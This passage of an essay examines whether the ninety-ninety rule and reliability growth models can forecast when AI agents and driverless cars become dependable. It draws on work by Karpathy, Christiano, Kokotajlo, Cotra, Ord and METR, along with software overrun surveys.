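Littlewood and Strigini's paper has data that can test this view. They used a statistical model to estimate a command and control system's mean time to failure after every tenth failure in testing, from the 40th to the 130th. Over that stretch, the estimate rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The system became about 3.65 times as reliable for 11.7 times as much testing. They call this a law of diminishing returns and report seeing it consistently in their work.

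Between the 40th and 80th failures, the system needed about 52 fixes for each doubling of its mean time to failure. Between the 80th and 130th, it needed about 45. The march of nines would predict such similar numbers, at least if work is measured in fixes. In testing time, however, a doubling took about 2.6 times as long in the later stretch as in the earlier one.

But the system improved by little more than half a nine, and another well-known pattern fits the same numbers. In the Duane model, the mean time between failures grows as a power *a* of the total test time, *T*^*a*, so a tenfold improvement takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much testing. The total number of failures grows as *T*^(1−*a*), so each tenfold improvement also multiplies the number of fixes. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* covers the model's use for planning test programs, tracking progress and setting targets.

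| Exponent *a* | Testing needed for each nine | Total failures after each nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 times as much | 2.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 10 times as many |
| 0.3 | 2,154 times as much | 215 times as many |

As *a* approaches 1, the increase in testing needed for each additional nine approaches tenfold, as in the evenly spread case. For Littlewood and Strigini's system, the first and last estimates give an exponent of about 0.53.

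The two patterns look alike over half a nine but lead to very different forecasts. The command and control system needs about 160 more fixes for its next tenfold improvement if fixes per nine stay constant, but about 900 if the Duane pattern continues. In the second case, the march of nines would be too optimistic, because later nines would take far more fixes than earlier ones, as well as far more testing.

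The Duane pattern can't continue forever in a program with a fixed number of faults, because it would eventually require more failures than the faults could cause. Bishop and Bloomfield make the related point that the ratio of testing time to mean time to failure, which kept rising in Littlewood and Strigini's data, can't exceed *N*/e, where *N* is the number of faults, and might later fall. They also note that, at the other extreme, a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults would never improve. How the reliability of a driverless car or an AI agent improves therefore depends heavily on whether it has a limited number of weaknesses or keeps meeting new kinds of trouble for as long as people use it.

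In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, each tenfold increase in use would uncover more faults than the last until engineers passed the middle of the curve, and fewer after that. Each additional nine of reliability would take about the same amount of work only near the middle.

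### How fast a fleet has to grow

If each nine takes ten times as much use as the one before, nines come at a steady pace only if use grows exponentially. In the evenly spread example, the last nine took 90,000 hours, which would take one car running day and night more than ten years and 100 cars about five weeks.

At Karpathy's pace of two or three nines in five years, each nine takes 20 to 30 months. If total driving has to grow tenfold for each nine, it has to double every six to nine months. With a Duane exponent of 0.5, it would have to double every three to four and a half months. A company could meet some of this need with simulated driving, but only to the extent that the simulation contains the situations that cause failures on real roads.

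Growth on this scale is easier for some products than for others. A company that sells cars with a human driver can accumulate a lot of driving experience before its software is dependable. A company that runs driverless cars has to make them fairly safe before it can put many on the road, so it gets less experience at the stage when it needs more. Software companies can run extra copies cheaply. Patel pointed out that an AI that writes code all the time would do seven years of human work in much less than seven years. Its rare mistakes would also appear sooner, and its makers could fix them sooner if somebody noticed them.

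A large user base also makes very rare faults matter. A fault that shows up once in 5,000 years of running would appear about once a year among 5,000 machines in constant use, and about 200 times a year among a million. Each failure gives engineers a chance to find the fault, but it also affects a customer.

Reliability stops improving at a steady pace when the fleet stops growing. A fleet of constant size adds use at a constant rate, so if adding the last nine to its reliability took two years, adding the next could take about 20. A forecaster who extrapolates from a period of rapid growth would miss this slowdown, as the manager in Cargill's joke does by counting lines of code.

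### New places and bad fixes

All of this assumes that people keep using the system in the same way, but an expanding company's customers rarely do. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several separate modes of use, each with its own faults. Whenever users start on a new mode, the failure rate jumps, because their hours on the other modes did not expose its faults. It falls again as they use the new mode, which gives a saw-tooth pattern instead of a smooth decline.

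They suspect this happened with the telephone switches. Some of the shortest times to failure came after extensive use, apparently because the company was installing switches at new sites with different settings and usage. A driverless car that moves to a city with snow, or an AI agent that moves from writing code to handling insurance claims, could lose nines of reliability in the same way. This supports Brooks's warning about scale, since the first few dozen customers expose a product to only a small part of what it will eventually have to handle. It also complicates the case for growing the fleet, because the added experience is of familiar roads unless the fleet expands to new cities, which brings new faults.

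Slow diagnosis also raises the limit on the failure rate. If engineers need to see a fault cause *d* failures before they can fix it, the limit is *d* times as high. With 100 faults and five failures per fix, it is 0.18 failures an hour after 1,000 hours instead of 0.037. Each further nine still takes ten times as long as the last, but the first one takes longer too.

Researchers disagree about how much bad fixes matter. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that they make little difference in the long run, because engineers will find and remove the faults that fixes introduce, just as they do other faults. Littlewood and Strigini reply, in effect, that nobody can wait for the long run with a safety-critical system, because one bad fix could do unlimited damage. They say engineers can be confident that a fix hasn't made things worse only after the system has run for a long time without a failure.

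Both papers are about programs that people write and repair by hand. Engineers improve a driverless car's neural networks largely by retraining them, which can change how the car behaves in many situations at once, so the assumption that a fix leaves other faults alone is doubtful. Adding a nine could take much less work than these models imply if one round of retraining removes a whole family of related failures, or more if it also breaks things that used to work. The mathematics explains why a long tail of rare failures can be slow to remove, but a forecaster can't use it to determine which of these effects is larger.

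### Proving that a system has another nine

Karpathy's perfect ride was also weak evidence of the car's reliability, however hard the remaining work was, because a car that failed on half its rides would still give a perfect one half the time. Karpathy says he is now very unimpressed by demonstrations, especially those people prepare just to show him.

If a system fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance of *m* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*m*. To be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than one time in ten, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure. The number rises to 299 for one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000. So even if each further nine of reliability takes the same effort to build, a tester needs about ten times as many trials to establish it as for the one before.

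Such testing becomes impractical for the most demanding uses. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish reliability this high, and that reliability growth models still require too much testing.

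Engineers may still be able to build such systems. In their 2000 survey, Littlewood and Strigini cite control and monitoring systems whose potentially safety-related functions failed about four times in 100 million hours. They also cite a tentative estimate for aircraft software of one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. But these figures came from long use in service, after somebody had decided to trust the software. Forecasters who say AI will be "reliable" by some year should therefore specify whether they mean the year when a system first fails rarely enough, or the possibly much later year when anyone can show that it does.

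## The view that AI progress does not belong with late projects

The arguments for delay so far depend on comparing AI with late projects, as in the outside view, or with driverless cars, as Karpathy does. Some forecasters think these are poor comparisons. They argue that most jobs tolerate mistakes better than driving does, that today's AI starts with abilities that car makers had to build, that extending a measured trend is different from planning a project, and that AI may speed up its own development.

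### Whether most jobs punish mistakes as driving does

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had just lost a series of bets on how soon driverless taxis would spread. He warned against concluding from cars that unreliability will hold back AI everywhere, which he thought put too much weight on one example. Most minutes of driving are easy, and good drivers are mainly those who don't slip up in the rare dangerous ones. Drivers also make a long run of snap judgments they can't check, whereas software engineers can think about their code and test it. Christiano added that when exceptional moments matter in other jobs, they matter more because of the opportunities they offer than because of the mistakes people could make.

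Checking can make up for a lack of reliability. Suppose an AI gets a share *f* of its attempts wrong, and a test catches a share *c* of the wrong answers without ever rejecting a right one. The AI tries again whenever the test rejects its work. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

*f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*).

If the AI gets 10% of its answers wrong (*f* = 0.1) and checking catches 95% of those (*c* = 0.95), about one accepted answer in 181 is wrong. The AI still has only one nine of reliability (90%), but the answers its users see have more than two (over 99%). Checking helps only if the AI can retry before its error does harm, which is not possible after a car hits a cyclist.

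The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. An AI that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time, and if it keeps trying, a wrong answer will eventually get past the test.

Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that failures in customers' software can do as much harm as failures in driving. This amounts to a reply to Christiano, though Karpathy wasn't addressing him. He called the possible harm from a software mistake "almost unbounded." He also considers software engineering harder than driving in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

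This doesn't refute Christiano, since a mistake can be very harmful and still be easy to catch in time. But security holes are both harmful and hard to catch, because a program that has one can pass every test of what it is supposed to do. By the formula, an AI that fails on a tenth of its attempts needs a test that catches about 99.99 percent of its failures to get wrong answers down to one in 100,000. The remaining work on reliability then has to go into the test.

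*AI Timelines* is a written debate from 2023 among Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy) and colleagues. Kokotajlo argued that AI agents don't have to avoid errors if they notice and recover from enough of them to keep the work moving. Cotra agreed that AI would have to cope with errors in this way, but wasn't convinced that it would learn to do so within four years.

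Christiano expected a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, and admitted that he had underestimated the gap for cars. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a shorter delay in jobs where people can check the work, but not to expect none.

### What general models supply from the start

Patel raised a different objection with Karpathy. Much of the time spent developing driverless cars, he said, went into reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as someone waving the car down the road. General models trained on text and images now have these abilities, so using one in a new field should be like taking a driverless car that already uses such a model to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

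The time this saves depends on when the car makers needed that work. At Karpathy's pace, a system with one nine needs 6.7 to 10 years to reach five nines. It would need 3.3 to 5 years if general models did half the work of each further nine, but still 6.7 to 10 years if they supplied only the first.

Cotra's account of the cars supports Patel on this point. She recalled that vision systems seemed good enough for driving years earlier, except in rare or deliberately confusing situations. They then had to become a fair amount bigger, and engineers had to do a lot more tinkering, before the cars started to become viable. So perception was part of both the early and the late work. But Cotra meant this as a warning, because she thought language models were weak in much the same situations.

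Karpathy only partly disagreed with Patel. He accepted that general models bring intelligence that transfers better between tasks, and that a special-purpose system may be harder to build because its abilities don't emerge from a larger effort. But he wasn't sure how much developers were getting without extra work. He said language models were still fallible and had many gaps to fill.

Patel also pointed out that a driving model has to react almost instantly, which he guessed keeps it small, and that an extra session with an AI costs far less than an extra car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and said he would expect much faster adoption. The million is a figure of speech, so forecasters can't use it as a multiplier, but it is still a large concession about AI that works entirely on computers, though not about robots.

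Other causes of delay remain, and Karpathy mentioned law, insurance and public attitudes. He asked what the AI equivalent would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars. He also suspected that driverless cars rely on remote human operators more than passengers realize. An AI agent could likewise look autonomous while people out of sight correct its work, and a forecaster who missed this would predict that the gap between demo and product will close sooner than it will.

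### Forecasting from a trend

The date a company sets for its own project is a different kind of prediction from a date someone reads off a graph. In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala separate predictions of when AI will reach a milestone (timelines) from claims that anyone who carries out a certain plan will achieve its goal (plans).

Kokotajlo argues that the planning fallacy applies when a forecaster imagines a series of steps, but not when the forecaster extends a trend. His example is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters who extend that trend don't halve its slope to allow for things taking longer than expected.

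A field also differs from a project in having many teams, and it reaches a milestone as soon as any one of them does. If five teams each had an independent one-in-three chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. But AI companies' chances aren't independent, because the companies use similar methods and compete for the same chips, so an obstacle that delays one may delay them all.

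Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every six months and has to rise 64-fold before AI can do a certain job. That would take six doublings, or three years. Correcting this forecast by the ninety-ninety rule's factor of 1.8 gives 5.4 years, which means the doubling time would have to lengthen from 6 months to 10.8. Software teams' record of missing their own deadlines is no reason to expect that slowdown.

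The three-year forecast could still be wrong in at least two ways:

- If the job requires ten times as much capability as the forecaster thought, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, which add 20 months. They would add the same 20 months to a forecast of 30 years.
- If the trend slows to half its speed, the remaining time doubles, however long it is.

This helps explain a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, about Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo would add about three years to an AI forecast to allow for it. Erdil would multiply the forecast, as he would in any field, unless he had a strong reason specific to that field not to. Erdil's median estimate was 40 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Adding three years makes that 43, while doubling it makes it 80. Adding a fixed number of years makes sense if forecasters tend to misjudge how much capability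 a job requires, and multiplying makes sense if they tend to misjudge the speed of progress.

Erdil did expect progress to slow. In his median scenario, companies keep enlarging their training runs for another five to ten years and then run into supply limits, while software progress slows too. Cotra also expected slower growth once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars, because companies would then have to wait for new data centers and chip factories. More recently, the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar criticism in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. One mistake he lists is assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate, which a forecaster can do without being an optimistic planner.

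Forecasts that start from a trend may also rest on an unstated plan. Kokotajlo had assumed that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to advanced AI. When none did, he admitted that he had more or less fallen for the planning fallacy, though he thought this had thrown his forecast off by only a few years. He also said that short forecasts look more like plans and long ones more like trends. His own was short, since he could easily picture AI doing nearly all remote jobs by 2025, two years away, and had doubled that time to get 2027. By his own account, then, the argument that trend forecasts avoid the planning fallacy applies better to forecasts like Cotra's, whose median was 13 years, than to his.

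Cotra had another reason to distrust a four-year forecast. She argued that almost any unresolved doubt makes such a date later, because there is little room for it to come earlier. When someone asked why the same wouldn't be true of a 20-year forecast, she replied that history has many more examples of big, difficult society-wide changes in 20 years than in four. This is also an outside view, but its reference class is social change rather than late projects, so an argument that AI isn't a project doesn't answer it.

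The length of task that AI completes half the time may be the wrong measure for questions about reliability. One reader of the debate was uneasy about using it to measure progress, since completing tasks half the time isn't the same as doing them as well as a person. A 50 percent success rate is also below 90 percent, the first "nine" of reliability. Forecasting dependable AI requires extrapolating a trend at a much higher success rate, or assuming that the gap between the task lengths at the two rates will stay the same.

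### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does part of the work of improving AI, the next steps may take less time than earlier ones, and any multiplier based on the past would be too high. Kokotajlo guessed in 2023 that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with an AI that did a remote engineer's job and thought at ten times human speed.

He meant progress in algorithms, not in the supply of computing power, and he attributed roughly half of past progress to each. If the two halves add up, making one of them ten times faster makes overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast. But the work may instead come in stages that must follow one another. If AI makes the stages that used to take half the time ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55 percent as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

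Oliver Habryka, who moderated the debate, doubted that faster engineering would bring advanced AI ten times sooner, because it wouldn't speed up the supply of chips. Cotra expected a tenfold gain eventually, but only after companies had reorganized their work around the new systems. Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI self-improvement might not work at all.

Reliability complicates Kokotajlo's argument. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, he agreed that AI systems were still unreliable, and predicted that the best ones would become reliable after AI had rapidly improved itself. That can happen only if unreliable systems do research well enough to start the self-improvement. In his forecast, AI could write research papers by the end of 2025, though they would often have bugs and would almost always be unimportant, and it could do the research dependably perhaps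 two years later. So even his forecast that AI will escape the usual delays includes a possible two-year gap between demo and product.

Brooks rejects the idea that generative AI will move faster than earlier technologies. After his essay came out in August 2026, a reader suggested that the cycle might now take about ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about his earlier examples, and wrote that the only reason to believe it was a wish to live at a special moment.

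Most of this reply restates the outside view that this cycle will be slow because earlier ones were. The remark about the reader's wishes is a guess about his motives and has no bearing on how long cycles take. To argue against self-acceleration, Brooks would have to show that earlier technologies also helped their own developers and that progress didn't speed up as a result. Computers might be such a case, since engineers have long used them to design better computers. Any speedup from that is already part of the measured trend, so a forecaster who added it again would count it twice.

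The reader gave no mechanism for the claim, which made it easy to dismiss. Kokotajlo gives one, but it applies mainly to research. Even if research sped up greatly, adoption might take about as long as Brooks's estimate of 20 years or more, because businesses would still have to change how they work.

### What each side would have to show

*Planning Fallacy* blames late projects on plans that assume everything will go smoothly. It cites the Sydney Opera House, which was ten years late and 100 million dollars over budget, and reports that more detailed plans tend to be more over-optimistic. Anyone who uses such projects to correct a predicted date for AI should show that the date came from that kind of plan. A comparison of a company's earlier targets with what it delivered would be good evidence. If the date was extrapolated from a graph, the critic needs evidence against the extrapolation,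 such as slowing investment or success rates that stall well short of what customers require.

People who want to exclude AI from the class of late projects have to show more than the lack of a plan, because some causes of delay don't depend on one. They would need records from ordinary use showing that tests catch nearly all serious failures, including kinds the testers hadn't anticipated. They would also need to show that products built on general models get from demonstration to dependable use faster than older products did in equally risky work. To show that AI speeds up its own development, they would need evidence that research gets faster while computing power stays the same. A count of the extra code engineers write wouldn't be enough.

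The answer may depend on the product. A company that uses AI to draft internal reports can check each draft and ask for another. If it lets AI move customers' money, it may find a mistake only after the money has gone, so driverless cars are a closer comparison in that case.

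## The objection that the rule can explain any outcome

Even with complete records of a project, people can disagree about whether the ninety-ninety rule held. Cargill didn't define 90 percent of the code or say when the code counts as finished. Anyone who applies his rule to a past project can therefore choose both definitions after seeing how the project went.

Suppose a team plans to build an app in 100 days and delivers it on day 120. Its records contain three measures of progress:

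| Measure | Day it reached 90 percent | Share of total time spent on the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 60 | 50% |
| Features | 96 | 20% |
| Tests passed | 108 | 10% |

A believer in the rule can cite the lines of code, which fit it exactly, while a skeptic can cite the tests, which show an even pace. Even if no measure fit the rule, the believer could still call whatever existed on day 60, halfway through, 90 percent of the project.

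If the team had delivered on day 100 as planned, a believer in the rule could say that the app wasn't finished because customers were still reporting bugs. Any on-time project can be dismissed as unfinished in this way, so only late projects end up counting as evidence. Hofstadter's law is even harder to refute, because it also applies to estimates that already allow for delays.

A confirmation is evidence for a rule only if it would have been less likely had the rule been false. If someone who believes the ninety-ninety rule would announce a confirmation 95 percent of the time whether or not projects slow down, the announcement is not evidence for the rule.

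### Karpathy's finish line

In an interview with Karpathy, for example, Patel asked why driverless cars had taken a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to thousands of cars on the road. Karpathy objected that the work was "not even near done." He later added that he didn't want to say that self-driving had taken a decade, because it was still unfinished.

He moved the start as well. Before describing his perfect ride of about 2014, he mentioned a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself on roads in 1986. With both ends loose, the ninety-ninety rule can produce very different dates:

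- If work began in 1986 and the 2014 ride was the 90 percent point, the first part took 28 years and the rest should end in 2042.
- If work began in 1986 and reached 90 percent only in 2025, the year of the interview, it should end in 2064.
- If the clock starts with the 2014 ride and 2025 is the 90 percent point, it should end in 2036.

Karpathy also called the cars unfinished because Waymo had few of them, they weren't economical, and they couldn't go everywhere in a city. Any of these could be used as the test for being finished, so a determined critic could switch to another whenever Waymo met one.

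In Karpathy's defense, he did say what would count as finishing. He explained that by self-driving he usually means self-driving at scale, where people no longer have to get a driver's license. This criterion is demanding, but he wasn't evasive, since he neither refused to name a criterion nor changed it once somebody had met it. Anyone can check his criterion by counting licenses.

His criterion still needs work. "Have to" could refer to the law or to convenience, and some people in big cities already manage without a license. A usable version would name a country, an age group and a share, such as fewer than half of American 25-year-olds holding a license. The criterion also measures adoption rather than reliability, since people might keep getting licenses for rural trips long after the cars were reliable enough.

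A larger problem is that Karpathy gave no date by which people would stop needing licenses, so his claim that the work isn't done can't turn out to be early or late. His forecast about AI agents does have a date, about a decade from October 2025, but the criterion is an agent that works like an employee or an intern, and two careful people could disagree in 2035 about whether agents had met it.

Christiano, in *Self-driving car bets*, puts his predictions in a more testable form. He thinks he would once have given driverless cars roughly a 30 percent chance of being in ten cities by July 2023. That prediction has a probability, a number of cities and a date, although he reconstructed the probability afterward. He also gives a 30 percent chance that, by July 2033, AI will have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would. This will be harder to judge, because economic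 impact is harder to measure than the number of cities.

### Which past cases to use

A forecaster who has settled on a completion criterion still has to choose which past cases to learn from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he paid is 1 percent if he is treated as a spectator, 90 percent as a Boy Scout and 67 percent as a Canadian.

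These numbers are enough to answer the question without any reference class. If Alfred hadn't paid, nine other Scouts and two other Canadians must have paid. That makes 11 payers, but there were only 10, so Alfred paid. A forecaster who only picked a reference class would have missed this.

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is relative to some condition. The chance that Alfred paid, given that he is a Scout, doesn't contradict the chance that he paid, given that he is Canadian. But Hájek concedes that a problem about knowledge remains, because anyone judging Alfred still has to decide which probability to rely on.

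Forecasters of AI have had the same dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls it "reference class tennis" and describes three classes for AI that improves itself:

- A blogger called taw compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true, and dismissed it.
- The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster. He extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two.
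- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that forecasts of continuity would be far too conservative.

Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say that his class was the right one all along.

Ordinary products raise the same problem. Suppose an insurer's AI agent mishandles one claim in ten, and its developer promises to cut this to one in 1,000 within 12 months, which requires two more nines of reliability.

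| Reference class | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier releases, all punctual | No correction | 12 months |
| Software projects that overran by 80 percent | 12 × 1.8 | 22 months |
| Driverless cars at Karpathy's pace | Two nines at 20 to 30 months each | 40 to 60 months |

Yudkowsky's test for forecasting from past cases is whether the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. The next assignment passes easily for students who always plan to finish their homework ten days early and always finish one day early. The comparison with driverless cars fails because the cars resemble each other far more than they resemble a claims agent. It may still be a useful analogy, but it isn't a forecast based on past cases. The comparison with software projects does better because those projects differ so much from each other. For the same reason, their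 overruns vary widely, so a forecast based on them should be a broad range.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument by invoking the outside view. He suggested comparing the track records of different ways of describing a case. The insurer would do this by checking which of the three classes best predicted when earlier agents became reliable.

In 2021, Kokotajlo urged forecasters to stop using the phrase "outside view." He guessed that only about a fifth of its uses still involved a reference class. In others, people were extending a trend, deferring to experts or reacting to a claim that sounded too strange. He wanted people to state which method they were using, though he had no objection to reference classes. Someone who cites the ninety-ninety rule should also state which method they are using.

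### Four versions that could turn out to be false

The rule becomes testable when its user commits to one version of it before the outcome is known.

| Version | What would count against it | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An overrun of 80 percent | Projects that typically finish on time, or take three times as long as planned | The original estimate, completion criterion and scoring date |
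| Half the time on the last tenth | An even pace | The start, unit of progress, 90 percent point, completion criterion and scoring date |
| Constant time per nine | Nines that take less and less time, or more and more | What counts as a failure, the unit (miles, trips or tasks), the date of the first nine, the number of nines needed and the scoring date |
| Time per nine that grows | A later nine that takes no longer than the one before | The same, plus how fast the time grows |

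The version of the rule that predicts an 80 percent overrun describes the typical project, so refuting it takes a group of punctual projects rather than one. If the median project takes 1.8 times as long as planned, each project has an even chance of finishing sooner than that. The chance that 16 or more out of 20 independent projects do so is about 0.6 percent, so such a result would be strong evidence against this version. When a project reaches 90 percent completion doesn't affect the test, because this version isn't about pace. The projects can be scored only after each has had 1.8 times its planned duration.

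Teams discover work as they go, so the share of time spent on the last tenth depends on which list of work is used to measure progress. Suppose a team lists 100 features, completes one a day and finds another 60 along the way, finishing on day 160. It reaches 90 percent of the original list on day 90 and spends 44 percent of its time after that, close to the half that Cargill's joke implies. But it doesn't reach 90 percent of the final list of 160 until day 144, which leaves only 10 percent of its time for the last tenth. A forecaster should use the original list, because nobody can identify the 90 percent point of the final list until the project ends.

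Karpathy claimed that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, not the same amount of time. Kevin Kelly likewise writes on his blog, *The Technium*, that the next nine takes "the same degree of effort," and adds that a team can reach it only by doing something in a new way. A company that hires more engineers might do the same work in fewer months, so a forecaster who turns effort into dates has to state what resources the company will have.

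*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses data published by the research organization METR to derive dates of this kind for AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon for 50 percent success was doubling about every seven months.

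Ord then assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If its 50 percent horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). For a one-hour task, 90 percent success requires a horizon of 6.6 hours, 99 percent requires 69 hours and 99.9 percent requires 693 hours. Each further nine requires a horizon about ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. By Ord's rounded figures, agents reach 90 percent success on tasks of a given length two years after they reach 50 percent, 99 percent after four years and 99.9 percent after six.

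This forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong, though it depends on a doubling time estimated in early 2025. If horizons doubled every four months, each additional nine of reliability would take 13 months.

Kwa and colleagues' data provide only a weak test. The 80 percent horizon doubled about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207, which suggests that the gap between success rates stays constant. But 80 percent is below 90 percent, the first nine, and they couldn't confidently measure horizons at 95 percent. They also found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, whereas Ord's assumption implies about three times. If their fitted curve holds at higher success rates, going from 90 to 99 percent would take 24 to 31 months.

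Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk rises, while Ord concluded in 2026 that it probably falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success rates against task length can't show who is right. If some tasks are much harder than others, risks that rise, fall or stay constant can all produce the same curve.

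Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. In one of his examples, an agent completes half of all tasks of a certain length. The chance that it completes the same task twice is about 33 percent if its risk of failure falls, 36 percent if it is constant and 43 percent if it rises quickly. Zhao's analysis of an older version of METR's data points to rising risk for five leading models, but human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI. In a newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

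A nine (a tenfold cut in failures) also means something different for a single task than for a mix of tasks. In Zhao's rising-risk example, if horizons double every seven months, a nine takes about 12 months on a single task once failures are rare. It takes about 29 months on the full mix, because the hardest tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A forecaster therefore has to name the tasks as well as the failure rate.

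One version of the rule says that each nine of reliability takes longer than the last. Unless it states how fast the time grows, no delay can count against it. Suppose the step from one nine (90%) to two (99%) took 24 months. If the time per nine is constant, the third nine should arrive 24 months later, but if it doubles, the third should take 48 months. Checking 36 months after the second nine whether the third has arrived would show which forecast was wrong.

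*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model development. That could mean each nine (a tenfold cut in failures) takes longer than the one before, but it would also fit a constant three years per nine. The paper's measure of reliability covers more than the failure rate, so it can't show how long a nine takes.

### Scoring the forecast against a rival

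A forecaster who predicts delay can look good if people check only whether the project was late. OpenAI's date for its automated AI researcher is March 2028, and the 80 percent version of the rule moves it to February 2030. If the system arrives in September 2028, and everyone agrees that it counts, OpenAI will be late, but its date will be wrong by six months and the rule's by 17. The rule's date is closer only if the system arrives after about February 2029.

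A forecast must also count as wrong if the system arrives before the predicted date. Otherwise, forecasters could avoid a penalty by naming a distant enough date. If the system arrived in June 2027, OpenAI's date would be off by nine months and the rule's by 32.

OpenAI's date is a target, so making a more accurate forecast may not be hard. A better comparison would be with a date that an outsider has extrapolated from a trend. Both forecasters should also give probabilities, because nobody can calculate how far off their dates were if the system hasn't arrived when the forecasts are scored.

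For instance, the outsider might give a 60 percent chance that the system will arrive by March 2028, and the rule's user 15 percent. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the system arrives in time, the outsider's penalty is 0.16 and the rule's user's is 0.72. If it doesn't, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.02.

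A single result could be luck, but Roth and Tolbert show that two forecasters who often disagree can't both remain consistent with the record over many cases. Suppose the rule's user gives each of 60 AI products a 20 percent chance of meeting its announced date, and a rival forecaster gives each 70 percent. If 15 meet their dates, the rate is 25 percent, which is close to the first forecast and far from the second. If 27 do, the rate is 45 percent and both forecasters were badly wrong. Nobody can run this test on a single event such as the arrival of dependable AI, so the rule's user first has to forecast whether many particular products will meet their dates.

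## How late software projects are, and whether the end takes half the time

Researchers have surveyed late software projects since the early 1980s, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether the typical overrun is close to 80 percent. There is much less evidence on whether the last tenth of the work takes half the time, because few companies record how fast a project progresses at each stage.

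### What the surveys found

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects run over budget or finish late, and that the average overrun in cost and effort is probably 30 to 40 percent. Three academic surveys measured the size of the cost overrun.

| Survey | Sample | Cost overrun |
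|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues, 1984 | 72 projects at 23 large US organizations, lasting 10.5 months on average | 34% |
| Phan and colleagues, 1988 | 191 US respondents, with projects averaging 102 person-months of work | 33% |
| Bergeron and St-Arnaud, 1992 | 89 Canadian respondents, with projects of more than 150 person-days | 33% |

The three figures agree less closely than they seem to, because the review labels the first a median and the other two means. Later work also reports overruns. For *A Survey on Software Estimation in the Norwegian Industry*, Molokken-Ostvold, Jorgensen and colleagues (2004) interviewed managers at 18 companies and the managers of 52 projects, and found an average effort overrun of 41 percent. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, an article in the magazine *IEEE Software*, gives an average of about 30 percent and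 reports that estimation accuracy has hardly changed since the 1980s.

None of the ten surveys drew a random sample. Known response rates ranged from 22.5 to 51.4 percent. Most of the surveys relied on managers to report their own overruns. Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that managers underreport them, in which case the true overruns are larger.

The surveys disagree about whether large projects overrun more often. Heemstra and Kusters received replies from 598 Dutch organizations and found overruns of at least 10 percent in 28 percent of all projects, but in 55 percent of those that took more than 200 person-months. Jenkins and colleagues found overruns equally common at every size. The Dutch survey grouped projects by the work they actually took, so part of the difference it found could be a statistical artifact described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in which projects that overran by chance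 end up in the "large" group.

### Money runs over by more than time does

These figures are for cost and effort. To correct a date, a forecaster needs figures for schedule overruns, which are scarcer. Of the ten surveys, only the one by Jenkins and colleagues gives an average delay, which is 22 percent, well below the same projects' cost overrun.

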